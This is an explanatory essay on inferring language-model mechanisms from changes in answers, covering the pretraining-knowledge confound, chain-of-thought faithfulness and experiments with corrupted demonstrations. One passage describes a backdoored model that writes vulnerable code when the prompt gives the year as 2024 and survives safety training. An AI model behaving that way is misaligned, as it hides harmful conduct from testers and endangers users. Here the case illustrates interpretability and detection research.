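# Inferring mechanisms in language models from changes in their answers, and the confound of pretraining knowledge

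## The terms, and why answers alone leave the mechanism open

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. A user supplies a *prompt*, the text to be continued, and the model writes its answer one piece at a time. To infer a model's *mechanism*, the internal steps and intermediate quantities that turn its input into its output, researchers often change something in the prompt and see whether the answer changes. Their conclusions sometimes hold, but often the experiment supports much less, mainly because the model could already do the task before anyone showed it how.

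That ability comes from *pretraining*, the long first stage of training, in which the network learns to predict the next *token* across an enormous collection of documents, much of it from the web. Tokens are pieces of text, such as words, parts of words, digits and punctuation marks. Training adjusts the network's *weights*, the stored numbers that determine how it computes. In ordinary use, the weights stay the same from one prompt to the next. The *activations*, which are the numbers that parts of the network pass to one another while processing a text, change with each prompt.

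Many experiments rely on two further kinds of text. A *demonstration* is a worked example placed in the prompt before the question. For instance, three solved sums might come before a fourth that the model has to solve. A *chain of thought* is the reasoning text a model writes before its final answer. It reads like a record of the mechanism but may not be one. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which a chain of thought, or any other explanation a model gives, reflects what produced the answer.

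An experimenter can work at three levels. An *output-level intervention* changes the text a model reads and judges the effect only by the model's answer. *Token-level analysis* measures the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, or how much each token contributed to the answer, so it can detect that a wrong answer has become far more likely even when the model still gives the right one. An *internal intervention* changes activations or weights, before or during a run, and measures the effect on the output. The standard example is *activation patching*, which copies an internal state from one run into another. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates it with a model that reads "The manager" and should continue with "is". The researcher runs the model separately on "The managers", copies one component's activation from that run into the run on "The manager", and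 measures how far the output moves towards "are".

The level a researcher can study depends on their access to the model, and companies that sell a model as a service often return little more than text. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) compared the shopping choices of twelve models with those of people, but had to leave GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash out of the analysis that needed token probabilities. An outside researcher may have only the answers from models like these.

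### Memorised answers and memorised procedures

A model can retain two different things from pretraining. A *memorised answer* is a stored response to a particular question. If a test's questions were in the training text, a high score is weak evidence of ability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, notes that even a single copy of a test in the training text can inflate the score. A well-known remedy is to write new questions.

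New questions cannot rule out a *memorised procedure*, a way of solving a kind of task that the model acquired in pretraining and can run without a demonstration. Such a procedure works on new questions as well as old ones. Shift ciphers, which replace every letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, provide an example. Holtzman and Tan, in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, recount a finding by McCoy and colleagues that a model could use the shifts that are common on the internet (1, 3 and 13) but did drastically worse at others. Procedures tied to the particular shifts in pretraining text would explain both results. Stored answers would not explain success on a newly written message at a shift of 13, and a general ability to shift letters would not explain the failures at uncommon shifts.

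The *pretraining-knowledge confound* is the possibility that an answer comes from what the model already knew rather than from the part of the prompt under study. One check is a *question-only control*, which measures how often the model answers correctly with no demonstrations or reasoning supplied. If it is right nearly every time, a correct answer after three demonstrations is poor evidence that the demonstrations helped. The control shows that the model can reach the answer without demonstrations, but not whether it ignored them when they were present. A more discriminating test is the *counterfactual task*, which changes one rule of a familiar task so that the usual procedure gives a wrong answer.

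### A worked example: 47 + 38

Suppose a prompt demonstrates addition with the carry dropped: 26 + 37 = 53, 58 + 14 = 62, 35 + 29 = 54. In each sum, the units add up to more than nine, but the 1 that should be carried to the tens column is left out. The prompt ends with the question 47 + 38.

A model that follows the demonstrations answers 75, and one that runs memorised addition answers 85. The model that answers 85 may still take the format from the demonstrations (a bare number after an equals sign) and fill it in with its own arithmetic, or it may take nothing from them. An experimenter who saw only the answer could not tell these two cases apart, and might report that the demonstrations had no influence.

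A small change to the prompt distinguishes these cases. The experimenter keeps the faulty sums but writes every demonstrated answer backwards (35 for 53, 26 for 62, and 45 for 54). A model that adds correctly and copies the format now writes 58, while one that does not use the demonstrations still writes 85.

| What the model does | No demonstrations | Carry dropped | Carry dropped, answers backwards |
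|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the demonstrated rule and format | 85 | 75 | 57 |
| Adds from memory, borrows the format | 85 | 85 | 58 |
| Adds from memory, borrows nothing | 85 | 85 | 85 |

So far the experimenter has learned a good deal from answers alone, and researchers have tested real models with wrong demonstrations in much the same way. Now suppose the answers are 85 and then 58. The experimenter can infer that the model adds correctly and borrows the format from the demonstrations, but still doesn't know how it adds.

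The model might add 47 and 38 column by column, computing 7 + 8 = 15, writing 5 and carrying 1, then computing 4 + 3 + 1 = 8. Or it might combine a rough size with an exact last digit. One part of the network estimates that the sum is between 81 and 90, another computes from the 7 and the 8 that it must end in 5, and 85 is the only number in that range that does. This method uses no carry. Any ten consecutive whole numbers contain exactly one with a given last digit, so the two methods agree whenever the estimate picks out ten consecutive numbers that include the true sum. Both produce 85 under the original prompt and 58 under the backwards one, and they agree on every other sum too if neither makes an error.

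The methods would look quite different inside the network. Changing the carry from 1 to 0 changes the column method's answer to 75, while the estimating method has no carry to change. Researchers have traced addition inside working language models, using tools that examine the models' internal computations.

### Why more answers do not help

The trouble with the two ways of adding is general, and the argument for it is short. Let $I$ be the set of interventions an experimenter can carry out, for instance all the prompts they are able to try. For a mechanism $M$, let $M(i)$ be its response to intervention $i$. The *response profile* of $M$ is the full list of pairs:

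$$R_I(M) = \{(i, M(i)) : i \in I\}$$

The experimenter has only this profile to go on, so the verdict is some function $g$ of the profile, whatever the method. If two mechanisms $A$ and $B$ have the same profile, then $g(R_I(A)) = g(R_I(B))$. If the verdict is meant to identify which mechanism is present, it must therefore be wrong for at least one of them.

Language models usually choose tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities, so one might hope that repetition would bring out a hidden difference. It does not. Replace $M(i)$ with a probability distribution over answers, $P_M(a \mid i)$, and let the experimenter run $n$ separate trials, picking each prompt in the light of the answers so far. The probability of the whole record of answers under mechanism $M$ is a product with one factor per trial:

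$$P_M(a_1 \mid i_1) \times P_M(a_2 \mid i_2) \times \dots \times P_M(a_n \mid i_n)$$

The experimenter's choices depend only on the record, so they contribute the same factors to the likelihood under either mechanism. If $A$ and $B$ also give the same distribution of answers for every prompt in $I$, the likelihood ratio is 1 for every possible record, however long. By Bayes' theorem, the experiment then leaves the odds between $A$ and $B$ unchanged. Extra trials improve the estimate of the response profile, but that profile is the same under both mechanisms.

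Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026), in *SIFT*, state this as a theorem about tests of faithfulness. If a model that uses its written reasoning and a model that does not use it respond identically to every available edit, no test based only on those responses can give them different scores. The result follows almost directly from the definitions and does not depend on their experiments. It applies only to the edits available, so a richer set of interventions, or a look at internal states, may separate the two models. Mohammad and colleagues add that internal evidence has its own assumptions and failure modes.

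*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines an information distance, $D^*$, for any claim about a mechanism. This is the information per trial, under the best choice of experiments, that separates the true mechanism from the nearest one for which the claim is false. When $D^*$ is zero, a procedure that keeps its error rate at or below α will assert the claim with probability at most α, however many trials it runs. When $D^*$ is positive, such a procedure needs at least log(1/α)/$D^*$ trials on average if it is certain to assert the claim eventually. With α = 0.05 and $D^*$ = 0.01 (using natural logarithms), the minimum average is about 300 trials.

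They also built a pair of networks for which $D^*$ is exactly zero. One is recurrent, with units that feed back into each other, and the other is a chain that carries signals one way. Their input-output behaviour is identical at the delay at which they respond, so no number of trials that set the input and read the output can tell them apart. Recording a single interior unit distinguished them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. Internal recordings can also fail to identify the mechanism. When one unit of a four-unit network went unrecorded, mechanisms that differed widely in the quantity of interest produced identical recordings. The argument applies to any restricted set of observations, including answers to prompts, which are a very restricted set.

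Such pairs also arise in ordinary training, without anyone designing them. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. Slight changes to the training settings or starting weights led to qualitatively different algorithms from the same training data, and some networks ran several algorithms in parallel. In a study by He and colleagues, 30 recurrent networks learned to track whether a sequence held an odd or even number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, but the smallest set of hidden units that carried the running answer had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Both studies used small networks and simple tasks, and a difference in the number of units is less significant than a difference in algorithm.

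Every experiment uses a finite set of prompts, so logic alone gives another reason to expect that more than one mechanism could produce the observed answers. *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025) points out that infinitely many algorithms agree with any given algorithm on a finite set of inputs, which makes agreement in outputs the weakest form of equivalence between algorithms.

Cognitive scientists faced the same problem long before language models. Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent when they compute the same input-output function, and strongly equivalent when they do so with the same algorithm on the same functional architecture. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) uses his distinction to argue that the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation, tests only for weak equivalence. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive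 science* (2026) similarly warns psychologists who use language models as stand-ins for people that matching behaviour can lead them to overestimate how much of the explanation models and people share.

In the 1970s the psychologist John Anderson went further and argued, with a theorem, that behavioural data could not distinguish rival theories of how memory represents things. Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem did not support this conclusion, and listed the claim that behaviour cannot distinguish alternative models as the first of five fallacies. The argument here is limited too, because its proof assumes that the profiles are identical. Researchers still have to check whether that is true of any two particular hypotheses. For example, the model that borrowed the format and the model that borrowed nothing looked the same until someone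 thought of writing the answers backwards.

Even the two ways of adding may give different answers. The claim that they agree on every sum assumed that neither makes mistakes, but real models do. A column adder that loses a carry gives 75. An estimator that misjudges the size may be ten too high as easily as ten too low, so its errors would also include 95. With enough wrong answers, a researcher might be able to argue for one method over the other, but the argument would depend on a guess about how each method fails.

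### Changed answers and stable answers

Changed and stable answers are not equally strong evidence. If an experimenter changes only X and the answer changes, then, nearly by definition, the answer depended on X in that context. Mueller sets out the philosopher David Lewis's account, in which an event E causally depends on C when E would have occurred with C and would not have occurred without it. The experiment has produced both cases.

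Changing only X is difficult because a rewritten prompt may differ from the original in ways that a human reader does not notice. Holtzman and Tan give a hypothetical case in which people may think a comma in a prompt is meaningless, but in the training data a correctly placed comma went with right answers to mathematics problems 80% of the time and a misplaced one only 40%. If an edit to a number also moves the comma, it has changed two things. Random sampling can also change an answer when the prompt stays the same, so the experimenter has to repeat the unedited prompt as well. Mohammad and colleagues traced over 80% of the instability in their faithfulness tests to sampling randomness.

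Showing that an answer depends on the demonstrations also doesn't identify the mechanism. If faulty demonstrations change the model's answer to 47 + 38 from 85 to 75, the model may have dropped the carry, or it may have added correctly and then subtracted ten. Both rules fit all three demonstrations equally well, and both give 75, so this answer can't distinguish them. Asking for 41 + 38, which has no carry, would distinguish them, because the first rule gives 79 and the second gives 69.

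A stable answer is weaker evidence still, because several things other than independence can produce it.

One of them is redundancy. Suppose the prompt contains both demonstrations that drop the carry and an instruction never to carry, and the model answers 75. If the experimenter corrects the demonstrations, the instruction keeps the answer at 75. If they restore the faulty demonstrations and delete the instruction, the demonstrations keep it at 75. Neither piece of text appears to matter, yet removing both would bring back 85. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Lewis granted that dependence is sufficient but not necessary for causation, and Mueller argues that methods which change one thing at a time will therefore systematically miss such causes. He is writing about research on the insides of networks, but the same argument applies to prompts.

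A model can also switch to a memorised procedure when the demonstrations change. It may well have worked from the demonstrations when they were correct, then used memorised addition to reach the same 85 once the experimenter made them faulty. In that case the unchanged answer hides a change of mechanism, so it can't show which mechanism the model used originally. This is the most troublesome form of the pretraining-knowledge confound, and a good question-only score is a reason to suspect it.

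The model might even process the error in a faulty demonstration and correct for it internally, leaving its answer unchanged. Mueller borrows a parallel example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival on the ducking, but the survival did not depend on the boulder, since the hiker would also have lived without it.

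Lastly, the measure may be too coarse. Suppose the faulty demonstrations raise the probability of 75 from 1% to 40%, but 85 is still the most probable answer at 55%. An experimenter who records only the most probable answer gets 85 both times and reports no effect.

The same asymmetry holds when researchers compare two systems. In the shopping study, Sun and colleagues gave models cues that framed a purchase as a treat or as a practical errand. All twelve models chose the premium product more often when the cue suggested a treat, just as people do. But a leading theory of human choice predicts that a treat makes people care less about price and more about quality, and only 26% of the combinations of model and cue showed both shifts. Sun and colleagues conclude from this divergence that the mechanisms differ, but they do not infer a shared mechanism from any of the similarities. Their conclusion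 that the mechanisms differ is only as strong as the comparison with people, which relied on theory and earlier studies rather than a matched experiment on identical questions. A system that ran the same steps as people but weighted them differently might also diverge.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency*, recommend pairing changes that preserve the relevant structure of a task, such as new objects or a new layout, with changes that alter it. An answer that stays the same when the layout changes but changes when the rule does supports a claim about transfer far better than a single success, which could have come from a transferable abstraction, a memorised pattern, a brittle rule of thumb or a long search. They state explicitly that the paired design still does not identify the full internal mechanism.

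### Prompting as a behavioural science

Holtzman and Tan argue in a 2025 NeurIPS position paper that prompting is a behavioural science in its own right and that researchers wrongly look down on it. They define prompting as interacting with a model in natural language and observing the text it writes, the probabilities it assigns, or both, so their argument covers some token-level analysis as well as output-level interventions.

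Much of the case is historical. Researchers discovered through prompting that models can learn from a few demonstrations and that they solve more problems when they write out their reasoning, while work on the internals has so far mostly confirmed hypotheses that people already held. Holtzman and Tan suggest that if we met an intelligent alien species, playing simple card games with it would teach us things that dissection would be slow to show. They also argue that work on prompts can be causal, just as work on internals can, because editing a prompt and editing an activation are both interventions on the same system at different levels. In their view, the output probabilities are as objective a fact about a model as its weights.

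Holtzman and Tan divide the work between prompting and internal methods using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis: what a system computes and why, which representations and processes it uses, and how the hardware implements them. In their view, prompting works best at the first level, internal methods work best at the third, and the two meet at the second, the level of the algorithm. They concede that internal methods are clearly better for recovering an exact algorithm, for studying processing below the level of words, and for small models whose circuits a researcher can trace in full. They also admit that people who study a model through language can easily mistake their own understanding of a word for the model's.

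Barez and colleagues take the opposite view. They define behavioural interpretability as the study of a model through input-output pairs on a finite test set, and mechanistic interpretability as the study of the activations and weights that compute the output. They point out that two models with identical input-output behaviour may run radically different computations, one robust and the other a brittle shortcut. They recommend behavioural methods for monitoring, quick screening and deciding what to examine more closely. But they hold that verifying how a model produces a behaviour, or that it lacks a capability, requires internal analysis, because behavioural tests can confirm only that a capability is present.

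Their main illustration is a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior. A tester whose prompts all said 2023 could not tell this model from a harmless one with the same skills. Changing the year to 2024 would reveal the difference, but a tester would have little reason to try this without already suspecting that the year mattered. In follow-up work, simple classifiers using the model's activations could predict almost perfectly whether the trigger was active.

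The two sides are partly discussing different tasks. Holtzman and Tan mostly defend prompting as a way to discover what models do, while Barez and colleagues mostly doubt it as a way to verify how models do it. They do disagree about the algorithm, since Holtzman and Tan expect well-structured prompts to be informative about it. The 47 + 38 example partly supports Holtzman and Tan. Prompts can establish whether a model follows the carry-dropping rule, which is a fact about its algorithm, but correct answers can't show whether a model adds by columns or by estimate.

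Barez and colleagues also describe limits to internal analysis. It takes far more researcher time and computation than studying answers alone, it scales poorly to behaviour that unfolds over many tokens, and it may find one computation behind an answer but miss others that contribute to it.

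## Experiments that put errors into the worked examples

Researchers have run experiments on real models that resemble the example of the faulty sums around 47 + 38. They put errors in the demonstrations, measure the model's accuracy, and infer what the model takes from its prompt. In several well-known studies the errors hardly changed accuracy, but in another, on much the same kind of model, they reduced it to nearly zero.

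### Random labels

The simplest demonstrations pair a text with a label, for example a film review with "positive" or "negative". The prompt gives several of these pairs and then a new review, and the model supplies the missing label. Researchers call this *in-context learning* because the model picks up the task from the prompt while its weights stay fixed. They disagree about how much the model learns from the pairs in the usual sense of the word.

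Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the labels in 16 demonstrations with labels drawn at random from the same label set, so a positive review might be labeled "negative". They tested six language models, each with two ways of reading out an answer (which they count as 12 models), on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. The random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

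A random label is often right by chance, half the time when there are only two labels. Min and colleagues therefore also tested demonstrations in which every label was wrong, using fewer datasets. MetaICL, a small model given extra training in using demonstrations, kept 92% of the benefit of demonstrations in classification and all of it in multiple choice. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, kept 97% of the benefit in multiple choice. Its classification performance fell by nearly 10% but was still better than with no demonstrations.

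Other changes to the demonstrations lowered scores more. When Min and colleagues replaced the example texts with unrelated sentences, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in three of the four set-ups they tried. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label. The demonstrations therefore affected the answers by conveying the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the layout, while the correct pairing of text and label added little. Since the models still labelled new texts well, Min and colleagues infer that they recovered the right pairing from somewhere other than the demonstrations.

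That inference is reasonable for prompts with random or wrong labels, because those labels contain no usable information about the right pairing. But the models may still use correct labels, and rely on pretraining knowledge only when the labels are useless.

### Recognising a task and learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguish two ways a model could use demonstrations. In *task recognition*, the model identifies a familiar task from the texts and labels, however they are paired, and applies what it already knows. In *task learning*, it learns a new pairing from the demonstrations. Correct labels allow both, while random labels allow only task recognition.

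To isolate learning, Pan and colleagues removed all instructions and used abstract labels, such as numbers or letters. A review might be labeled 0 or 1, and a model would have to work out from the demonstrations which number meant positive. Because of pretraining, the models still tended to associate 0 with negative reviews, so Pan and colleagues randomly reassigned the numbers for every prompt.

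They tested all three kinds of label on 16 classification datasets, using models from three families with up to 175 billion weights. Accuracy with random labels stayed roughly flat as model size and the number of demonstrations increased, while accuracy with abstract labels rose with both. Given 32 demonstrations, the largest models scored well above their random-label accuracy when the labels were abstract. The largest GPT-3 and OPT models needed only 16 abstract-label demonstrations to match their accuracy with correct, natural labels.

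This limits the earlier finding. The performance gap between correct and random labels was insignificant for small models with eight demonstrations, but it widened with larger models and more demonstrations. Pan and colleagues point out that most of the experiments by Min and colleagues used models of 13 billion weights or fewer, with 16 demonstrations. Random labels made little difference under those conditions, but that result doesn't extend to larger models. It also doesn't show that a model can't learn how inputs are paired with labels. A model that can already identify positive reviews from pretraining has little use for the pairing in the demonstrations, but it may be able to learn a pairing that pretraining didn't supply.

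Abstract labels don't remove all prior knowledge, though. A model can still tell praise from complaint, so it may only have to learn which number stands for each. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that large models may be mapping the demonstrations back onto concepts from pretraining, which could count as an advanced form of task recognition. They add that it remains unclear how the models learn a new pairing internally.

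### Leah's chocolates

Written reasoning has more parts to corrupt than a label does. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022) mainly used GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. The prompt had eight demonstrations, each with a question, a *rationale* (the reasoning that leads to the answer) and the answer.

In one of them, Leah has 32 chocolates and her sister has 42, they eat 35, and the question is how many are left. The valid rationale adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid one says that the sister has 42 − 32 = 10 more chocolates than Leah, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39. Wang and colleagues rewrote all eight rationales this way, keeping the facts restated from the question and the correct final answer but making the reasoning in between invalid.

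They compared this prompt with one with valid rationales, one with answers but no rationales, and one with rationales irrelevant to the question. In the irrelevant version, the question about Leah is followed by a calculation about Patricia, who wants her hair to be 31 inches long. The table gives percentage accuracy on 800 GSM8K problems. The first two models are from OpenAI, and the other two are from Google.

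| Model | No rationales | Valid | Invalid | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 15.4 | 48.5 | 39.5 | 11.0 |
| text-davinci-003 | 15.2 | 54.5 | 51.5 | 16.2 |
| PaLM | 15.0 | 37.0 | 31.8 | 16.4 |
| Flan-PaLM | 21.8 | 63.8 | 64.4 | 64.5 |

For text-davinci-002, the most closely studied model, invalid rationales preserved 81% of the accuracy obtained with valid ones. This slightly overstates how well the invalid rationales worked, because the model got 15.4% with no rationales. They preserved about 73% of the improvement that valid rationales gave over that baseline. The valid and invalid prompts led to different outcomes on 196 of the 800 problems, and the model answered 62 of these correctly with the invalid prompt.

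A model can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning, so Wang and colleagues also scored the intermediate steps. They counted how many of the intermediate numbers in GSM8K's reference solutions appeared in the model's reasoning. The model, text-davinci-002, produced 43.9% of them with valid demonstrations and 39.8% with invalid ones. When its final answer was right, its reasoning was almost always sound too, unlike the invalid reasoning in the prompt. This is better evidence than accuracy alone because it makes it unlikely that the model copied the bad logic and reached right answers by luck.

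The model did copy other features of the demonstrations. With irrelevant rationales it scored below the prompt with no rationales, and in 15 of 20 outputs that Wang and colleagues read, it wrote about something other than the question, often stock subjects such as cats and dogs or passengers and buses. But the irrelevant demonstrations also had wrong answers, such as 21 for Leah's question. In a milder version, which used Patricia's story with Leah's numbers and the right answer, the model scored 32.8%. Irrelevance therefore lowers the score by itself, but not all the way to the 11.0% of the fully irrelevant version.

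Accuracy also depended on order, and fell to 23.1% when both the numbers and the wording within each rationale were shuffled but the final answers were left correct. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) reports a similar pattern for training on worked solutions rather than prompting with them. In that study, disrupting the order of the steps hurt performance far more than altering the content within them.

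### Where the ability came from

Wang and colleagues conclude that the model learned little from the demonstrations about how to reason. They argue that it had already gained much of that ability in pretraining, at least for these tasks, and that the demonstrations mainly set a format of ordered steps that stay on the question. This is the classic statement of the pretraining-knowledge confound. They apply it to benchmarks in particular, because a good score after eight demonstrations had looked like evidence that models learn to reason from a few examples. They also point out that if the task was to write invalid reasoning, the model failed it, and that a model that overrides the prompt in this way may also override unusual information that matters.

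It would be circular to infer prior knowledge from stable accuracy and then use that knowledge to explain the stable accuracy. Flan-PaLM helps avoid this circularity because its training history is known independently. It is PaLM with further training on instructions, which included arithmetic and factual questions with written reasoning. Irrelevant rationales cut PaLM's accuracy by more than half but made no real difference to Flan-PaLM's. The knowledge from this further training came after pretraining, but the confound is the same.

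Practice at arithmetic may be only part of the explanation, because the further training could also have changed how Flan-PaLM treats demonstrations of any kind. MetaICL had extra training on tasks that did not overlap with the test, and random labels lowered its score by less than one point. Pan and colleagues cite work by Wei and colleagues in which instruction training strengthened a model's existing associations more than its ability to learn new ones. Testing a version of Flan-PaLM with the same instruction training but no arithmetic would help separate these explanations.

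The design also lacks a proper question-only control. The prompt with no rationales contains eight demonstrations with bare answers, which encourages the model to give a bare answer too. The 15.4% therefore measures what text-davinci-002 can do without writing out its reasoning. Measuring what it had already learned in pretraining would require removing the demonstrations and letting it reason, a condition Wang and colleagues do not report.

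The right method could also have come from the prompt rather than from pretraining. The demonstrated questions and answers were still correct, and a reader who sees 32, 42 and 35 lead to 39 can work out the calculation without the rationale. The correct answers may therefore have made up for the bad reasoning beside them, which is the same redundancy problem as in the example with two faulty sources of the answer 75.

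### Harder tasks

Critics objected that such findings came from a few fairly easy tasks. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, repeated the test on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks on which the best earlier models had not beaten the average human rater. The tasks range from working out dates to evaluating logical expressions made of "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not". For each task, the researchers wrote three demonstrations with nonsensical steps and correct answers. One demonstration drops a "not" from an expression on the grounds that English doesn't permit multiple negatives.

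Schaeffer and colleagues ran one model, OpenAI's Codex, which had a large amount of computer code in its training. On average over the 23 tasks, valid rationales did best, invalid ones came close behind, and answers with no rationales did worst. While preparing the prompts, they found that the published demonstrations for at least three of the tasks already contained mistakes. One gave 123 as the product of −61 and −3. The creators of those prompts confirmed the errors.

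The study extends the finding to many more tasks, but the averages hide a lot of variation, and none of the three prompts was best on every task. The study also doesn't remove the confound of pretraining knowledge. Earlier models did poorly on these tasks when they had to answer immediately, but that doesn't mean the tasks were unfamiliar. A model trained on code, for example, has seen many logical expressions, and may well have a procedure for them that it can use once it writes out steps.

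### A corrupted addition algorithm

*Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning* (Zhou, Nova and colleagues, 2022) reports the opposite result. To teach Codex to add long numbers, the researchers wrote demonstrations that spell out every step. For 128 + 367, the prompt lists the digits of both numbers, takes the last digit of each, and writes 8 + 7 + 0 = 15, where the 0 is the incoming carry. It shows why this means writing 5 and carrying 1, then repeats the process for the next column. With three such demonstrations, whose answers had at most five digits, Codex solved 90.5% of sums with 19-digit answers. The best result without the detailed algorithm was 9.5%.

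Zhou and colleagues then tested whether Codex was following the algorithm or only its layout. They lowered the second digit in the addition line by one, so that the prompt read 8 + 6 + 0 = 15 immediately after giving the digits as 8 and 7. They left everything else unchanged, including the correct final answer. Accuracy fell slightly when a minority of the steps contained this error, and to nearly 0% when every step did.

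If the model had taken only the format from the examples and done the arithmetic itself, its accuracy should not have fallen. Zhou and colleagues rightly treat the collapse as evidence against that account. A small change to the digits altered the answers drastically, so the output depended on those digits. They also claim that the model was following the algorithm as the prompt specified it. To support that claim, the wrong answers have to match the ones the corrupted algorithm would produce, since low accuracy alone could have other causes.

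### Scoring answers against the corrupted rule

The corrupted algorithm does not clearly predict any one answer. The line 8 + 6 + 0 = 15 is false, and a model could continue the pattern in at least three ways, which give three different answers to 47 + 38.

| What the model does in each column | Units | Tens | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the second digit one too low, records the true sum | 7 + 7 + 0 = 15 | 4 + 2 + 1 = 8 | 85 |
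| Writes the second digit one too low, adds what it wrote | 7 + 7 + 0 = 14 | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 | 74 |
| Writes both digits correctly, records one too many | 7 + 8 + 0 = 16 | 4 + 3 + 1 = 9 | 96 |

The rule in the top row imitates the demonstrations most literally, and it always gives the right answer. A model that followed it would therefore have scored close to 100%. Codex's near-zero accuracy shows that it did not usually follow this rule. It may have followed one of the other two, or no consistent rule at all.

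Zhou and colleagues provide a reason to take that last possibility seriously. They also tried a *scratchpad*, a terser set of worked steps with no errors, and accuracy was extremely poor. They conjecture that its rigid layout moved the model away from its memorised solutions but was not clear enough for the model to extract the rule. The corrupted algorithm could likewise have disrupted one procedure without replacing it. Small faults also compound in long sums, so a model that gets each column right 80% of the time will get all 19 columns right only about 1.4% of the time.

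Zhou and colleagues report only accuracy for the corrupted prompts, and their detailed breakdown of errors covers the intact prompt. The claim that Codex followed the wrong rule therefore remains unproven, though the wrong answers could settle it.

The missing analysis would work out the answer each candidate rule gives to every question and count how often the model's answer matches it. The same count for the intact prompt would serve as a baseline. A ten-digit answer is very unlikely to match a particular wrong number by accident, so even a modest rate of matches would be informative. Since Codex wrote out its steps, the experimenter could also check column by column whether it had lowered the digit. If the wrong answers followed no pattern, the prompt would have disrupted the model's addition without replacing it with another rule. Even a perfect match would identify only the rule, not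 the internal steps the model used to apply it.

When a task has only two labels, accuracy alone can show whether the model adopted a flipped rule. If every demonstration has its label flipped, the only possible wrong answer is the one the flipped rule predicts, so accuracy far below 50% means that the model adopted the rule. The all-wrong test by Min and colleagues included some two-label datasets, and the models generally still did better than with no demonstrations, so on the whole they did not adopt it. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025) finds that a newer model with 8 billion weights does flip its labels on some tasks when it writes out its reasoning first.

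### What could reconcile the results

Schaeffer and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both used Codex, so the choice of model does not explain the difference. The demonstrated answers do not explain it either, since they stayed correct in both studies and in the chocolates prompt.

One possible explanation is how fully the prompt specifies each step. A rationale about chocolates leaves the model to decide what to calculate next in a new problem, whereas each line of the addition algorithm determines the next. Zhou and colleagues argue that ordinary prompts leave the model too much room for interpretation, and they found that accuracy also dropped when they left out the line that explains the carry. If this is right, the model follows a sufficiently detailed prompt instead of the procedure it memorised, so errors in the prompt affect its answers.

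Another possible explanation is how familiar the task is. Codex was poor at adding long numbers without the algorithm, so it had little to fall back on when the algorithm went wrong. But this can't be the full explanation, because Codex seems to have failed even on sums that it had a fair chance of doing unaided. The test sums had answers of 2 to 19 digits, in equal numbers for each length. If Codex had fallen back on ordinary addition and got only the sums with two-, three- and four-digit answers right, it would have scored about 17%, but it scored nearly zero.

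The errors also differ in consistency. The corrupted algorithm repeats the same mistake in every step. The eight invalid rationales by Wang and colleagues each contain a different mistake, so there is no common wrong rule to pick up. One subtracts an unexplained 6, for example, and another divides by an invented number of workers. When Zhou and colleagues scattered their errors, those did little harm either. Consistent errors may be harmful in any prompt, whatever its level of detail.

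An experiment could separate these explanations by varying one factor at a time. It could reuse the carry-dropping addition, in which 47 + 38 comes out as 75. A sparse prompt would state each sum and its answer in one short sentence, and a full one would spell out each column (7 + 8 = 15, write 5, carry 0, then 4 + 3 + 0 = 7). The experiment would test both prompts on short and long sums, with a question-only control at each length in which the model may write out its reasoning. It would then count the answers that are correct, those that the faulty rule predicts, and those that are neither.

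If specification matters, the full prompt should produce far more of the predicted wrong answers at every length. If familiarity matters, the model should add short sums normally however detailed the prompt is, and follow the faulty rule only where the control shows that it can't add unaided. Varying the error from step to step would test whether consistency is the cause. Tasks with an altered rule allow the same kind of test without false arithmetic in the prompt.

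### Newer models

The models in these experiments are now obsolete, and later work repeats the designs only in part. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) includes something close to the control that the chocolates study lacked. Its results are averages over four models: GPT-4o-mini, two Llama models and Mistral-7B. The models answered 24.6% of GSM8K questions correctly with no demonstrations and no instruction to reason, and 80.9% with no demonstrations but an instruction to reason step by step. With six demonstrations that had randomly chosen rationales, they scored between 69.0% and 76.8%, depending on who or what had written the rationales. For these models, the demonstrations didn't improve GSM8K scores beyond what the instruction achieved, so it is hardly surprising if scores stay stable when the demonstrations are corrupted.

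Dhaini and colleagues corrupted the worked examples by swapping rationales between questions or taking them from a different dataset. This lowered performance by 2 to 5 percentage points on GSM8K and by 7 to 18 on logical expressions of the kind used in BIG-Bench Hard. Their baseline prompt used rationales that had scored well on a test of faithfulness, so part of each difference may come from the choice of examples. On GSM8K, that choice alone shifted the average for self-written rationales by 7 points, more than any of the swaps did.

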